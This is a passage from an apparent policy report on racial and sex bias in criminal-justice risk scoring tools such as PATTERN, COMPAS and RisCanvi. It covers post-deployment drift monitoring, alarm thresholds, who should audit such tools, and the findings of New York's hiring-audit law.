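The second argument is the strongest because a developer can use race while training the formula and then apply the same formula to everybody, without asking any prisoner's race. The other two depend on evidence that race itself raises scores, which the COMPAS data support only weakly. All three give little support to separate cut-points, which require the agency to look up each person's race before rating them.

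Agencies are far more willing to score men and women differently. For example, a man and a woman might both be 28 and have a high-school diploma, four to six criminal history points and an untreated drug problem, but no violence, escapes, prison offences or completed programmes. PATTERN's general tool gives the man 28 + 16 − 2 = 42 points, which is medium risk, and the woman 24 + 16 − 6 = 34, which is low risk. As a result, only the woman can earn the extra credits.

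The usual defence of separate scales for men and women is that they are more accurate. In the 2018 group, 49% of men and 31% of women were rearrested or returned to custody within three years, so a shared scale would probably overstate women's risk. The same reasoning would support separate scales by race, since the general tool overstates Black men's risk. Accuracy therefore cannot explain why agencies accept separate scales by sex but refuse them by race. The law partly explains it, because courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to sex classifications, a lower standard than for race, though even sex classifications are disputed. There is also a moral reason for more caution about race, because racial differences in rearrest may come from policing. Separate scales would make those differences part of the rules, which would particularly disadvantage Native American men.

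### Restricting or withdrawing the tool

If no adjustment brings the gap within the tolerance, the agency can limit how it uses the score. For example, a low score could speed up a release, while a high score could lead only to an offer of help or a full review by a caseworker. This protects people from the worst effects of a false positive without discarding the tool's information. Ending the tool's use for only one racial group would be another racial classification, so a restriction should normally depend on the type of decision and apply to everyone.

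Whether withdrawal helps depends on what replaces the tool. *Flaws plague a tool meant to help low-risk federal prisoners win early* (Johnson, 2022) quotes Melissa Hamilton, who studies risk assessment, as saying that PATTERN is better than the "gut instinct" of flawed humans. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai believe that minorities would be less disadvantaged without such a tool, and that their findings could support abandoning automated risk assessment. Neither view is backed by a direct comparison between PATTERN and the decisions that officials would make without it. In Dane County, the judge alone seemed to make fewer mistakes than the tool would have, but that may not hold elsewhere. An agency should therefore compare its tool with its own earlier decisions before withdrawing it. The First Step Act requires the Department of Justice to have a risk assessment system, so the department could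 replace PATTERN but could not do without a tool unless Congress changed the law.

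## Monitoring after deployment

A tool that passed every test before launch can become unfair later, even if nobody changes its formula. This is called drift, which happens when a system's performance changes over time because people, policing, practice or the model itself has changed.

### What changes after launch

| What changes | Example | Effect on the tool |
|---|---|---|
| The people assessed | Courts stop jailing people for minor theft | The prison receives fewer low-risk people, so base rates rise |
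| Policing | Police move patrols into one district | Rearrests rise there at every score |
| The law | A state legalises cannabis possession | Old convictions still add points, although nobody can now be rearrested for the same act |
| Users' habits | Caseworkers learn which entry raises a score and stop making it | The same score comes to mean a higher risk |
| The version | A supplier changes the weights or the software that fetches the data | Earlier test results no longer apply |
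| The tool's own effect | High scorers get closer supervision or more help | The outcomes no longer show what would have happened without the score |

The tool's own effect on outcomes is the hardest to recognise, because it can look like bias in the scores. Suppose that 60% of high scorers in both Group A and Group B would be rearrested without help, and that a rehabilitation programme cuts this to 40%. Staff give places to 75% of Group A's high scorers but only 25% of Group B's. The rearrest rates will be 45% for Group A and 55% for Group B. A differential prediction regression would make the tool appear to understate Group B's risk. If the agency responded by raising Group B's scores, it would penalise people for not having been given places. The agency should therefore record who got a place, and compare people with and without one separately. Even that comparison can mislead if staff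 chose the people most likely to succeed.

Changes in users' habits are easier to find, but only if somebody checks for them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how prisons use PATTERN. Its January 2026 report, *Federal Prisons*, explains that staff calculated reassessment scores by hand until August 2021, when the Bureau of Prisons introduced a button that fetches the data and calculates the score. The button ended arithmetic mistakes, but one staff member told the auditors that they did not know which factors went into a score, and someone who doesn't know that is unlikely to notice when a score is wrong.

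### What to log and how often to check it

For every person assessed, including those with low ratings, the agency should store:

- the date, the version of the tool and the cut-point in force;
- every fact entered, its source, and the resulting score and category;
- the official's decision, and the reason for any override;
- later programmes, supervision and the date of release;
- each outcome, and the date and coverage of the latest search for arrests;
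- the person's group, in a separate file with restricted access.

The agency can use the stored facts to score everyone again under a proposed new version and see who would change category before it goes live. It has to keep those facts for longer than the six months the EU AI Act requires for deployers' logs, because a three-year outcome would arrive long after that.

| How often | What to measure in each group | What it can reveal |
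|---|---|---|
| Monthly | Share rated high, average score, missing and late assessments | A new mix of people, a broken data feed or unequal delays |
| Monthly | 100 randomly chosen scores, recalculated from the original records | Scoring errors |
| Quarterly | Lenient and harsh overrides among people with the same score | Changes in how officials use the tool |
| Yearly | Outcomes one year after release, by score | Early signs of differential prediction |
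| Yearly | Outcomes three years after release, with all the measures in the test plan | Whether the tool still passes |

If 3% of all scores are wrong, recalculating a random sample of 100 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong score.

The monitoring plan should track delays in risk assessments. GAO found that the Federal Bureau of Prisons completed the first assessment within its 28-day limit for about 75% of the 57,902 people who entered its prisons between June 2022 and March 2024. An eligible prisoner needs two consecutive low or minimum ratings to earn credit at the higher rate, so late assessments can postpone the extra days of credit. If one group waits longer than another, the results will be unequal even if the scores are accurate.

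The accuracy of the inputs needs to be checked separately. GAO found 97 programmes and activities recorded as having a single participant, probably because staff had not closed old entries when prisoners transferred. One prisoner's file recorded one day of participation and then completion of a programme that usually lasts six to nine months. The auditors found the completion records generally accurate, which is reassuring because most of the points that PATTERN subtracts for programmes depend on completing them. Enrolling in a high-school equivalency course also lowers a score by one to three points.

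### Alarm limits that allow for chance

Suppose a prison checks its tool's false positive rate for Native American men every quarter, and the true rate stays at 30%. Each quarter, the prison gets results for 40 men who were not rearrested, so the tool should have rated about 12 of them high risk. The prison plans to investigate whenever the measured rate is more than 10 percentage points from 30%, meaning that the tool rated 7 or fewer of the men, or 17 or more, high risk.

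Chance alone will produce such a result in 12% of quarters. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.88⁴, or about 40%. If the prison checks five groups of this size, the probability is 92%. Staff who investigate repeated false alarms will probably stop taking alarms seriously.

A better limit depends on the group's size. The standard error of a rate is √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n], which here is √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 40), or 7.2 points. Factories have long set the limits on their quality control charts at three standard errors, which here would trigger an alarm only below 8% or above 52%. Limits this wide rarely cause false alarms, but they also miss many real changes. The last column below shows what happens if the true rate jumps to 45% and stays there.

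| Check | Limit | False alarm within a year | Real jump to 45% caught within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 men each quarter | 10 points | 40% | 99% |
| 40 men each quarter | 3 standard errors (22 points) | 1% | 62% |
| 160 men once a year | 3 standard errors (11 points) | 0.3% | 85% |

For a group this small, pooling four quarters works better than checking each one with a wide limit. The prison can still look at the quarterly figures, as long as it also adds them up. If 16 men instead of 12 have a high rating in each of four successive quarters, each result is 1.4 standard errors too high, but together they are 2.8 too high. A sensible plan is for an analyst to check the records for mistakes at two standard errors and for the agency to open a formal investigation at three.

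As in the test before launch, a lack of alarms in so small a group does not count as a pass.

### When outcomes take three years

Someone scored today may leave prison in two years, so their outcome three years after release won't be known for five years. An agency that waits for that outcome will be testing the tool as it was when the person was scored. The monthly measures and outcomes one year after release fill part of the gap.

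PATTERN's published counts show how well a one-year check would have worked. The table gives the general tool's positive predictive value (PPV) for men released in the fiscal year ending September 2019.

| Time since release | PPV, white men | PPV, Black men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 49% | 41% | 8 points |
| Two years | 64% | 57% | 7 points |
| Three years | 72% | 66% | 6 points |

The one-year figures would have shown the problem two years sooner but made it look somewhat larger. Among men who reoffended within three years, 63% of the white men did so in the first year, compared with 58% of the Black men. The National Institute of Justice's differential prediction regressions gave similar results for one-year, two-year and three-year outcomes. The agency should compare each new cohort's one-year results with those of earlier cohorts, because a tolerance set for three-year outcomes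 may not suit one-year results.

Early checks work poorly for rare outcomes. Of the 5,157 women in the same cohort, police rearrested 102 for violence in the first year and 285 within three years. A check after one year would have only 102 cases to split by race, too few to detect anything but a very large gap.

The length of follow-up must also be the same for everyone in a comparison. If most of Group A left prison three years ago and most of Group B left last year, Group B will look much safer even if the two groups behave identically. To use every record, an analyst can instead fit a survival model, which counts a person released eight months ago for only eight months.

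### Events that require a full retest

Some changes are too large to leave to the next yearly check. The agency should repeat the whole test when:

- the formula, the weights, a cut-point or the definition of an input changes;
- a new records system supplies the data;
- officials start using the score for another decision, or in another place;
- a new law or police policy changes who enters prison or what leads to arrest;
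- an investigation confirms a scoring error or a gap beyond the tolerance.

When an event such as a new formula makes new outcomes unavailable, the agency can rescore past prisoners from the stored facts and use the outcomes it already has. The Bureau of Prisons, for example, told GAO that it expected to replace SENTRY, the database that supplies PATTERN's facts, in September 2026. Even an exact copy of the formula will give wrong scores if the new system codes an old offence differently.

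For a language model, the court can test the model on a fixed set of matched cases every month and after each update the supplier announces. Results that shift without an announced update suggest that the supplier has changed the model. The court should keep these cases private so that they do not end up in a later model's training data.

### PATTERN: four reviews and one persistent bias

PATTERN has the most complete public monitoring record of any scoring tool described here. The Bureau began using it in January 2020, and the First Step Act requires a review every year.

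| Review published | Main content |
|---|---|
| January 2021 | Errors in the scoring, coding and definition of risk factors |
| December 2021 | Version 1.3, rebuilt from corrected data |
| March 2023 | 37,874 people released in fiscal 2018 |
| August 2024 | 40,293 people released in fiscal 2019 |

The first review, the National Institute of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021), reported that outside consultants had checked the tool's data and code and found scoring errors that its developers had missed. The Bureau of Prisons corrected its score sheets but kept the old weights, because the Department of Justice wanted to consult experts and get the Attorney General's approval before changing them. Version 1.3 came into use in April 2022, about 15 months after the review, and left the racial differences in place.

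The latest review compares reoffending rates among people of the same sex with the same score. Each figure below is the group's rate minus white people's rate, in percentage points. A negative figure means the tool overstates the group's risk relative to white people's.

| Group | General tool, men | Violent tool, men | General tool, women | Violent tool, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
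| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |
| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |

\* Not statistically significant at the 5% level.

Correcting both tools could help some Black men and hurt others. The general tool overstates their risk and the violent tool understates it, so corrections would lower their general scores and raise their violent scores. A prisoner needs a lower rating on both tools to earn the extra credit.

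The National Institute of Justice reports that the general tool's bias against Black people continued to worsen. For Black women, the gap grew from 6.9 points in the fiscal 2018 cohort to 7.9 in the next. Judging by the size of the groups, the standard error is about 1.5 points for each figure and about 2 for the change, so the 1-point rise could easily be chance, although a gap of 7.9 points could not. The evidence of a trend is better for Black men, whose gap grew from about 5 points to 6.6, an increase of roughly twice its standard error. Over the same year, the gap for Hispanic men shrank from about 6 points to 4.3.

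Changes in policing may explain some of these shifts, but they cannot explain all of the gap for Black women, because the tool already overstated their risk in the samples used to develop it. That part of the gap is a defect in the original tool rather than drift, and a test before launch could have found it.

### What the agency did about it

The Department began by changing the general tools' cut-points in April 2022. According to the National Institute of Justice, its staff consulted eight outside experts that year, including Goel, Huq, Mayson and Skeem. The Department also held two meetings that September with researchers and advocates, who urged it to count convictions instead of arrests and to add more factors that prisoners can change. In 2023, the statistician Greg Ridgeway joined the review team, and the Bureau began working with Berkeley on reconviction data.

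By January 2026, none of this had led to a new version. Department officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution, that researchers were still developing strategies, and that it was too soon to know whether they could obtain and use the reconviction data.

The reviews also became less frequent. The gaps between them grew from 11 months to 15 and then 17, so GAO was generous to conclude that the Department had validated the tool annually. The next review was to cover people released in fiscal 2020, including the first to leave prison after staff had scored them with PATTERN in live use. No such review has appeared. GAO still named the August 2024 review as the latest, and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' public list, *AG Reports on FSA*, showed nothing newer in January 2026. In September 2026, the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced a new office to oversee the First Step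 Act. Its duties include legal compliance and evaluation, but the announcement does not mention PATTERN or racial bias.

The missing review matters because every published result comes from scores that researchers calculated afterwards, for people whose release did not depend on them. Fiscal 2020 would have been difficult to interpret because the pandemic affected releases and arrests. The Bureau was also still using the version with errors, so reviewers would need to test both the scores that staff used and recalculated ones. Later years should be more informative. The Department told Congress that a proper study of reoffending under the Act should start with people released in fiscal 2023, after the main revisions. By October 2026, at least three years had passed for everyone released in fiscal 2020 through 2023, so the delay is no longer due to waiting for outcomes.

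PATTERN's yearly tests measured the bias for each group and made it public, but did not remove it. The Act requires the Attorney General to reduce disparities as far as possible but sets no deadline, so the same problem and the same promise of more research could appear in every review. A monitoring plan can avoid this by attaching a deadline and a default remedy to each tolerance. For example, if people with equal scores differ by more than 5 points in two successive cohorts, the agency might have six months to adopt a correction. If it missed the deadline, the cut-point would rise by a fixed amount for everyone unless the head of the agency published reasons for not raising it. A higher cut-point would not make the scores mean the same thing for each group, but fewer people would lose time because of a rating the agency knows is biased.

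## Who should carry out the checks, and who should see the results

Outside consultants confirmed PATTERN's racial bias, and the First Step Act required the Department of Justice to publish their findings. Few other justice tools have had comparable scrutiny. Sargeant (2026) mapped 45 AI tools in or around the UK justice system in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review for the Nuffield Foundation, a British charity that funds social research. The review found no public evaluation for 37 of the tools, and the evaluation of one more was still under way. Of the 27 tools already in use, 22 had no public evaluation.

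Government bodies carried out three of the seven published evaluations, all of government tools. Academics carried out three, and a vendor commissioned the seventh. Only three of the 45 tools are for criminal justice, so the count is weak evidence about prison scoring tools. Agencies may have run tests they never published. But Sargeant also found no UK study that compared a justice tool's performance between demographic groups, so even the evaluated tools may not have been tested for bias.

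Sargeant describes an Australian study that made such a comparison. University researchers worked with the legal charity Justice Connect to test software that sends requests for free legal help to the right team. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the software's choices that were correct with the share of correct answers it found. The score was 0.671 overall but 0.540 for older people, and the gap remained in the areas of law that the software handled best.

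### Who controls the auditor

An agency can leave a bias test to the vendor, do it itself, or hire academics or a commercial auditor. It can also use an accredited body, meaning an organisation that an official authority has approved to certify others. A regulator may intervene later, and defence lawyers, journalists and researchers may test the tool without being asked.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. The lowest grade is self-review, followed by review by a second team under the same management. Next is a separate organisation paid by the body it audits, the arrangement used in most outside audits of algorithms today. The highest grade is for an auditor that is appointed and paid by someone other than the body it audits and has an enforceable right of access.

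PATTERN's consultants fall into the third grade. The National Institute of Justice hired them, and both it and the Bureau of Prisons are part of the Department of Justice. The consultants still criticised the tool, but the Department controls when the next review is published, and that review is overdue.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

Most providers of AI systems used in justice in the EU will assess their own systems. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the provider of any system in points 2 to 8 of Annex III follows a procedure called internal control, which involves no outside body. Those points include the Act's high-risk uses in prisons, migration and the courts, apart from biometric systems such as facial recognition. The provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark.

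Biometric systems may need approval from a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to certify products. According to the Act's recitals, it is appropriate to limit outside assessment in an initial phase because certifiers' experience is in product safety and the risks here are different. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other uses. Until then, a prison service that builds its own scoring tool can choose the fairness measure, set the threshold, run the test and certify the result.

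Public authorities may inspect a system later, but they may never do so. Each member state must name a market surveillance authority for these systems, either its data protection authority or a body with similar independence. That authority can demand the documentation and the data sets used for training and testing. It can also see the source code if it needs the code to assess compliance and its other checks have been insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, can obtain documentation and ask for a technical test if the documents are not enough. Inspections must not interfere with judges' work on cases.

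These powers exceed anything a commercial auditor has, but an authority has to decide to use them. Outsiders may struggle to prompt an inspection, because providers register law enforcement and migration systems in a part of the EU database that the public can't see. A defence lawyer could look up a registered system that helps judges research the law, but not a prison's reoffending score. The main duties do not apply until December 2027, so the arrangement has no track record yet.

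### What New York City's audit law produced

The best-studied requirement for bias audits comes from hiring. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain screening software to have an independent auditor test it every year and to post a summary of the results online. The auditor reports each group's impact ratio, the figure used in the four-fifths rule. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using software that produces a very low one.

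For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched for audits from 391 employers in autumn 2023 and found 18. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the software replaces human judgement, overrules it or counts for more than any other criterion. Each employer decides whether its software meets that test. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

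A similar threshold would exempt many tools in the courts. Judges usually describe a risk score as one factor among several, so a county could decide that its bail tool needed no audit. An audit mandate for justice tools should apply whenever an official sees the score, however much weight the official claims to give it.

In the audits that employers did post, only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would not meet that threshold. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a legal reason to withhold a low ratio, because it can help someone sue them for discrimination.

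In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find. Just over half contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with the earlier result than it seems to, because one audit can contain dozens of ratios and the later sample was larger. Missing data was a bigger problem, as 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants.

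Missing race data can change the result of a check. Suppose a prison records 100 prisoners as Black and its tool rates 60 of them low risk, compared with 70% of white prisoners. The ratio is 0.60 ÷ 0.70 = 0.86. Another 40 prisoners have no recorded race. If all 40 were Black and rated high risk, the low-risk rate for Black prisoners would be 60 ÷ 140, or 43%, and the ratio would fall to 0.61. Gerchick and colleagues made this kind of calculation for the hiring audits that reported how many people had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the rest.

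New York City did little to catch bad audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of a review by the New York State Comptroller, reports that city officials found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. City officials had not consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller's staff also called the city's hotline with test questions about hiring software, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. The city has agreed to most of the recommended changes.

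### Three checks of Catalonia's prison tool

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi since 2009. The tool uses 43 facts about a prisoner to rate the risk of reoffending as low, medium or high, and judges see the rating when they consider parole. At least three teams have examined it, each with different access.

The audit company Eticas examined RisCanvi without inside access, which it calls an adversarial audit. It interviewed prisoners, lawyers and prison staff, and analysed public data on 3,600 people released in 2015. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* reports that RisCanvi was unreliable, that prisoners were often unaware of their risk classification, and that staff changed its results in fewer than 5% of cases. The interviews provided information that error rates could not. The statistics are weaker evidence because the tool may have changed since the data were collected. According to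 Desmarais (2024), in *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds*, its developer, Antonio Andrés Pueyo, replied that it had changed substantially since 2015. Eticas had used the only public data set it could find.

The Spanish firm Dribia had the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020. Desmarais reports that Dribia found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, report that the same audit found a high false negative rate and significant differences in false positive rates between Spanish nationals and foreigners. Both accounts could be right if Dribia considered the differences too small to be serious, but readers can't judge that from Dribia's conclusion alone.

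Outside researchers with enough access can suggest improvements to a tool as well as find its faults. The academics Singh and Castillo obtained records of more than 17,500 releases, 17 times as many as RisCanvi was trained on. They wrote a program to apply Catalonia's legal rules on who counts as a reoffender and checked it against labels specialists had assigned. They then built models that were more accurate than RisCanvi and had smaller gaps in error rates.

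### Comparing the candidates

| Who checks | Access | Skill | Independence | Cost | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Full for the model, limited for local outcomes | Knows the tool best | None | Usually part of the price | Commissioned one of seven published UK evaluations |
| Agency | Full for local records; the model only if the contract allows it | Often limited | Low | Staff time | UK government bodies published three evaluations of government tools |
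| Contracted academics | Whatever the agency grants | High in statistics | Moderate | A research contract | Found PATTERN's scoring errors and confirmed its racial bias |
| Commercial auditor | What the client and vendor hand over | Varies | Low to moderate, because the client pays | A fee for every audit | Many incomplete audits in New York |
| Accredited body | Set by law or by the certification scheme | Checked by the accrediting authority | Moderate, because the client usually pays | Probably high | None yet for justice scoring tools |
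| Regulator | Can demand records | Varies widely | High, unless it runs the tool | Public money | City officials in New York missed most of the problems that state auditors found |
| Defence lawyers and outside researchers | One client's file, or public data | Varies | High | Low for the agency, high for them | ProPublica exposed COMPAS's unequal error rates; Eticas had only old data on RisCanvi |

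Contracted academics have the best record in carrying out these checks, but only a few cases support this. PATTERN's reviewers also had unusually good conditions, with national arrest records and a duty to publish. If a county pays a professor to write a confidential report, that report may be no more useful to the public than a commercial auditor's.

Accreditation may improve an auditor's skill without giving the public a bias test. For example, the international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems. Their certificates show that a company has procedures for managing its AI, but not that a tool's false positive rates are similar for Black and white defendants.

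### When the client or vendor controls the audit

*Auditing Work* (Groves and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 16 people who worked with New York's audit law. One auditor said the official guidance barely mentioned how to sample data, and a dishonest auditor "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some employers had let one department audit another and called it independent. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

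*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the rules let the auditor decide how to access the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether an audit covers the software alone or the whole hiring decision. In a court, the equivalent choice would be between testing a bail score and testing the decisions judges make with it.

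The law allows auditors to use invented test data when real data are scarce, and Gerchick and colleagues found audits that used random numbers as applicants' scores. Random scores are, on average, the same for every race, so such an audit will usually make the software look fair whatever it does. They also found an auditor that gave "passed" verdicts even to tools with no demographic data for most applicants. None of that auditor's published audits recorded a failure.

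The city can require an audit from an employer but not from the vendor that built the software, so auditors had to persuade vendors to hand over data. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes prevented vendors from doing so. A court or prison has more bargaining power before it buys a tool than afterwards, so it should put the auditor's access into the contract.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends safeguards for audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI, and these could also help with bias testing of legal AI. An audit firm should not depend heavily on one client's money or sell consulting to the companies it audits. Staff should wait before moving between the audit firm and a company it audits, and the firm should disclose any financial ties. Some New York auditors disagree with the limit on consulting. One told Groves and colleagues that clients needed help with their data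 before a good audit was possible. An agency can address both concerns by hiring one firm to prepare the data and another to run the test.

The evidence for changing who picks and pays the auditor is stronger, though it comes from pollution control. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo and colleagues (2013) assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than others to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. An algorithm audit is also harder to repeat than a smoke measurement, but a regulator could rerun the code on the same records.

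### When a participant sends false figures

Several small courts may want to share an audit because none has enough cases alone. Suppose they test a language model that recommends release or detention. Each court runs the model on its own files and sends the others only the number of files and the number of release recommendations for Group A and for Group B, so no court has to share a confidential file.

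| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest courts | 500 of 1,000 released | 300 of 1,000 released | 20 points |
| One dishonest court's invented files | None | 400 of 400 released | |
| Combined | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 700 of 1,400 (50%) | None |

One court has made the gap disappear, and the others can't detect this from the totals. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in an experiment where 20 honest auditors tested how a model classified online comments. The true gap between two religious groups was 23 percentage points. Two dishonest participants were enough to bring the estimate within the range that counted as fair, and a third pushed it past zero.

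Biswas and colleagues divide the audit into rounds and fix the number of requests that each participant makes per round. An honest participant keeps sampling from the same files, so its results should stay fairly steady, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its figures to cancel out everyone else's. The method therefore gives less weight to participants whose new figures do not fit their own earlier ones. Discarding all unusual results would not solve the problem, because an honest court may serve an unusual population.

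In the experiments, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49% of the participants were dishonest. Models close to the limit were harder to classify correctly. The method assumes that an organiser approves every participant, that the model's owner cannot recognise test requests, and that dishonest participants do not coordinate. The last assumption is doubtful for courts, because one vendor could coach several of its customers. Courts that share an audit should therefore also let an independent body inspect a random sample of the files behind each set of counts.

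An auditor can also fail because it shares the tool's weaknesses. Suppose a court uses one language model to summarise files and another to check the summaries, and each overlooks 10% of serious omissions. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the omissions. But if they are variants of the same model and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* treats shared components and who pays the auditor as separate tests of independence. A court can reduce the risk by having people check a sample of the summaries.

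### Should an auditor question the tool's objective?

An auditor can carry out every check correctly and still approve a tool that predicts the wrong thing. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) gives the example of software that chose American patients for extra care by predicting what their treatment would cost. Health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. A closer measure of need would have raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

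Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to answer four questions: who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits and who bears the errors, and who can contest a decision. The first question is especially useful for scoring tools. An auditor of PATTERN would have to record who chose rearrest as the outcome, what alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. The Department's published responses cover some of this information, but few agencies disclose as much.

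One objection is that auditors have no authority to decide what a prison should predict. Congress ordered the Department of Justice to assess the risk of reoffending, and a statistician who dislikes that policy can't overrule it. An audit that covers too much may also measure each thing poorly. A sensible limit is to let the auditor investigate the objective but leave the choice to the responsible officials. The auditor can rerun the test with reconviction as the outcome and report whether the racial gap changes, and the officials should then have to respond publicly.

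### Trade secrets and the defence

In 2016, a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost spotless prison record but a high COMPAS score. As the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler reported in 2017, he found a mistake in one answer on his form. He could not show how much it had raised his score, because COMPAS's maker kept the weights secret.

The formula should not be kept secret from the defence, although companies argue that competitors could copy a published formula and agencies may worry that people will learn how to manipulate their scores. A judge can order disclosure to a defence expert and forbid the expert to share what they learn. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the source code of DNA-matching software on those terms. The Wisconsin court in *Loomis* could have required similar access, but required only a written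 warning. The fear of manipulation is also weak for facts such as age and past convictions, which prisoners can't change, and prisons want prisoners to complete programmes even if they do so to lower their scores.

A lawyer with the formula and one client's file can check the facts, recalculate the score and see how changing an answer affects it, but she can't test for bias. To calculate a false positive rate, she would need the scores and outcomes of many other people. Even a public defender's office that combined all its files would have data only on its own clients. Similarly, Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets a person affected by certain decisions ask the deployer to explain the system's role, but not to hand over data on everyone else.

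Different people therefore need different information.

| Who | What they should see |
|---|---|
| The person scored | Every fact entered, the points for each, the category, the cut-point and how to correct a mistake |
| Their lawyer's expert | The formula, or a way to run the tool with changed answers, plus earlier test results |
| The public | Counts of ratings and outcomes for each group, and the full audit report |
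| The auditor and regulator | All of this, plus individual records, override decisions and the source code if needed |

### What a public report should contain

Counts are more useful than percentages or a verdict. PATTERN's reviews give the number of people in each group at different scores, with and without a rearrest, so outsiders can calculate measures that the reviewers did not choose. A report on any scoring tool should include:

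- the tool's version, the date of first use, the cut-point and the decisions it informs;
- the dated test plan, with every measure that the auditor calculated;
- the source and dates of the records, and whether any data were invented;
- true and false positives and negatives for each group, including combinations of race and sex;
- the number of people with missing group data or outcomes, and how the results could change if they were included;
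- who chose and paid the auditor, and what the auditor could not see;
- what the agency will do about any failure, and by when.

Some groups may be so small that a published table could identify someone. The agency can combine several years of results for those groups before publishing them, and give the auditor the full figures.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding New York's audits, partly because some companies replaced old reports with new ones at the same web address. They recommend a central public archive, a standard format that computers can read, and a requirement to keep earlier versions. An archive would also reveal overdue reports if the regulator keeps a list of every tool in use.

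### A division of labour

The evidence favours splitting the work, because no candidate combines access, skill and independence.

1. **The vendor** supplies its own test results, the formula and a working copy of the tool for testing. The contract requires this and lets the agency publish what it finds.
2. **The agency** keeps complete records, monitors the tool and answers for the choice of outcome, measures and tolerances. It does not mark its own final test.
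3. **An outside research team** runs the full test before launch and repeats it at fixed intervals. The regulator assigns the team and pays it from a fund to which every agency or vendor contributes.
4. **The regulator** publishes the report, has specialists rerun a sample of the analysis, and can order the agency to correct or suspend the tool.
5. **Defence lawyers and independent researchers** check individual scores and challenge the published analysis.

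This fits the Council on Criminal Justice's advice that experts independent of both the vendor and the agency should validate high-risk tools, but it goes further by not letting the agency choose the expert.

Cost is the most obvious objection. A small county can't pay for a research team, and a fixed fee might lead it to use an untested spreadsheet that falls outside the rules. Counties that use the same tool could share one audit, as long as someone also tests whether the results differ between counties. The rules should cover any score that officials use, including one from a spreadsheet.

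A regulator may also lack skilled staff or the will to act. New York City's officials had legal powers but missed most of the problems in what they reviewed. A second public body caught the failure, which is a reason to have an auditor such as GAO inspect the regulator. For tools that judges use, a regulator controlled by the government could threaten judicial independence. A judicial council could regulate those tools instead, but judges would then be supervising judges, so publishing the results outside the judiciary would matter even more.

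The hardest objection to answer is that none of these regimes has been shown to reduce discrimination. Wright and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell whether New York's law had reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. PATTERN's reviewers measured the same bias repeatedly while the Department looked for a solution. The regulator in this arrangement therefore needs the power to order a correction. A government could introduce the new rules in stages to test whether that power works.
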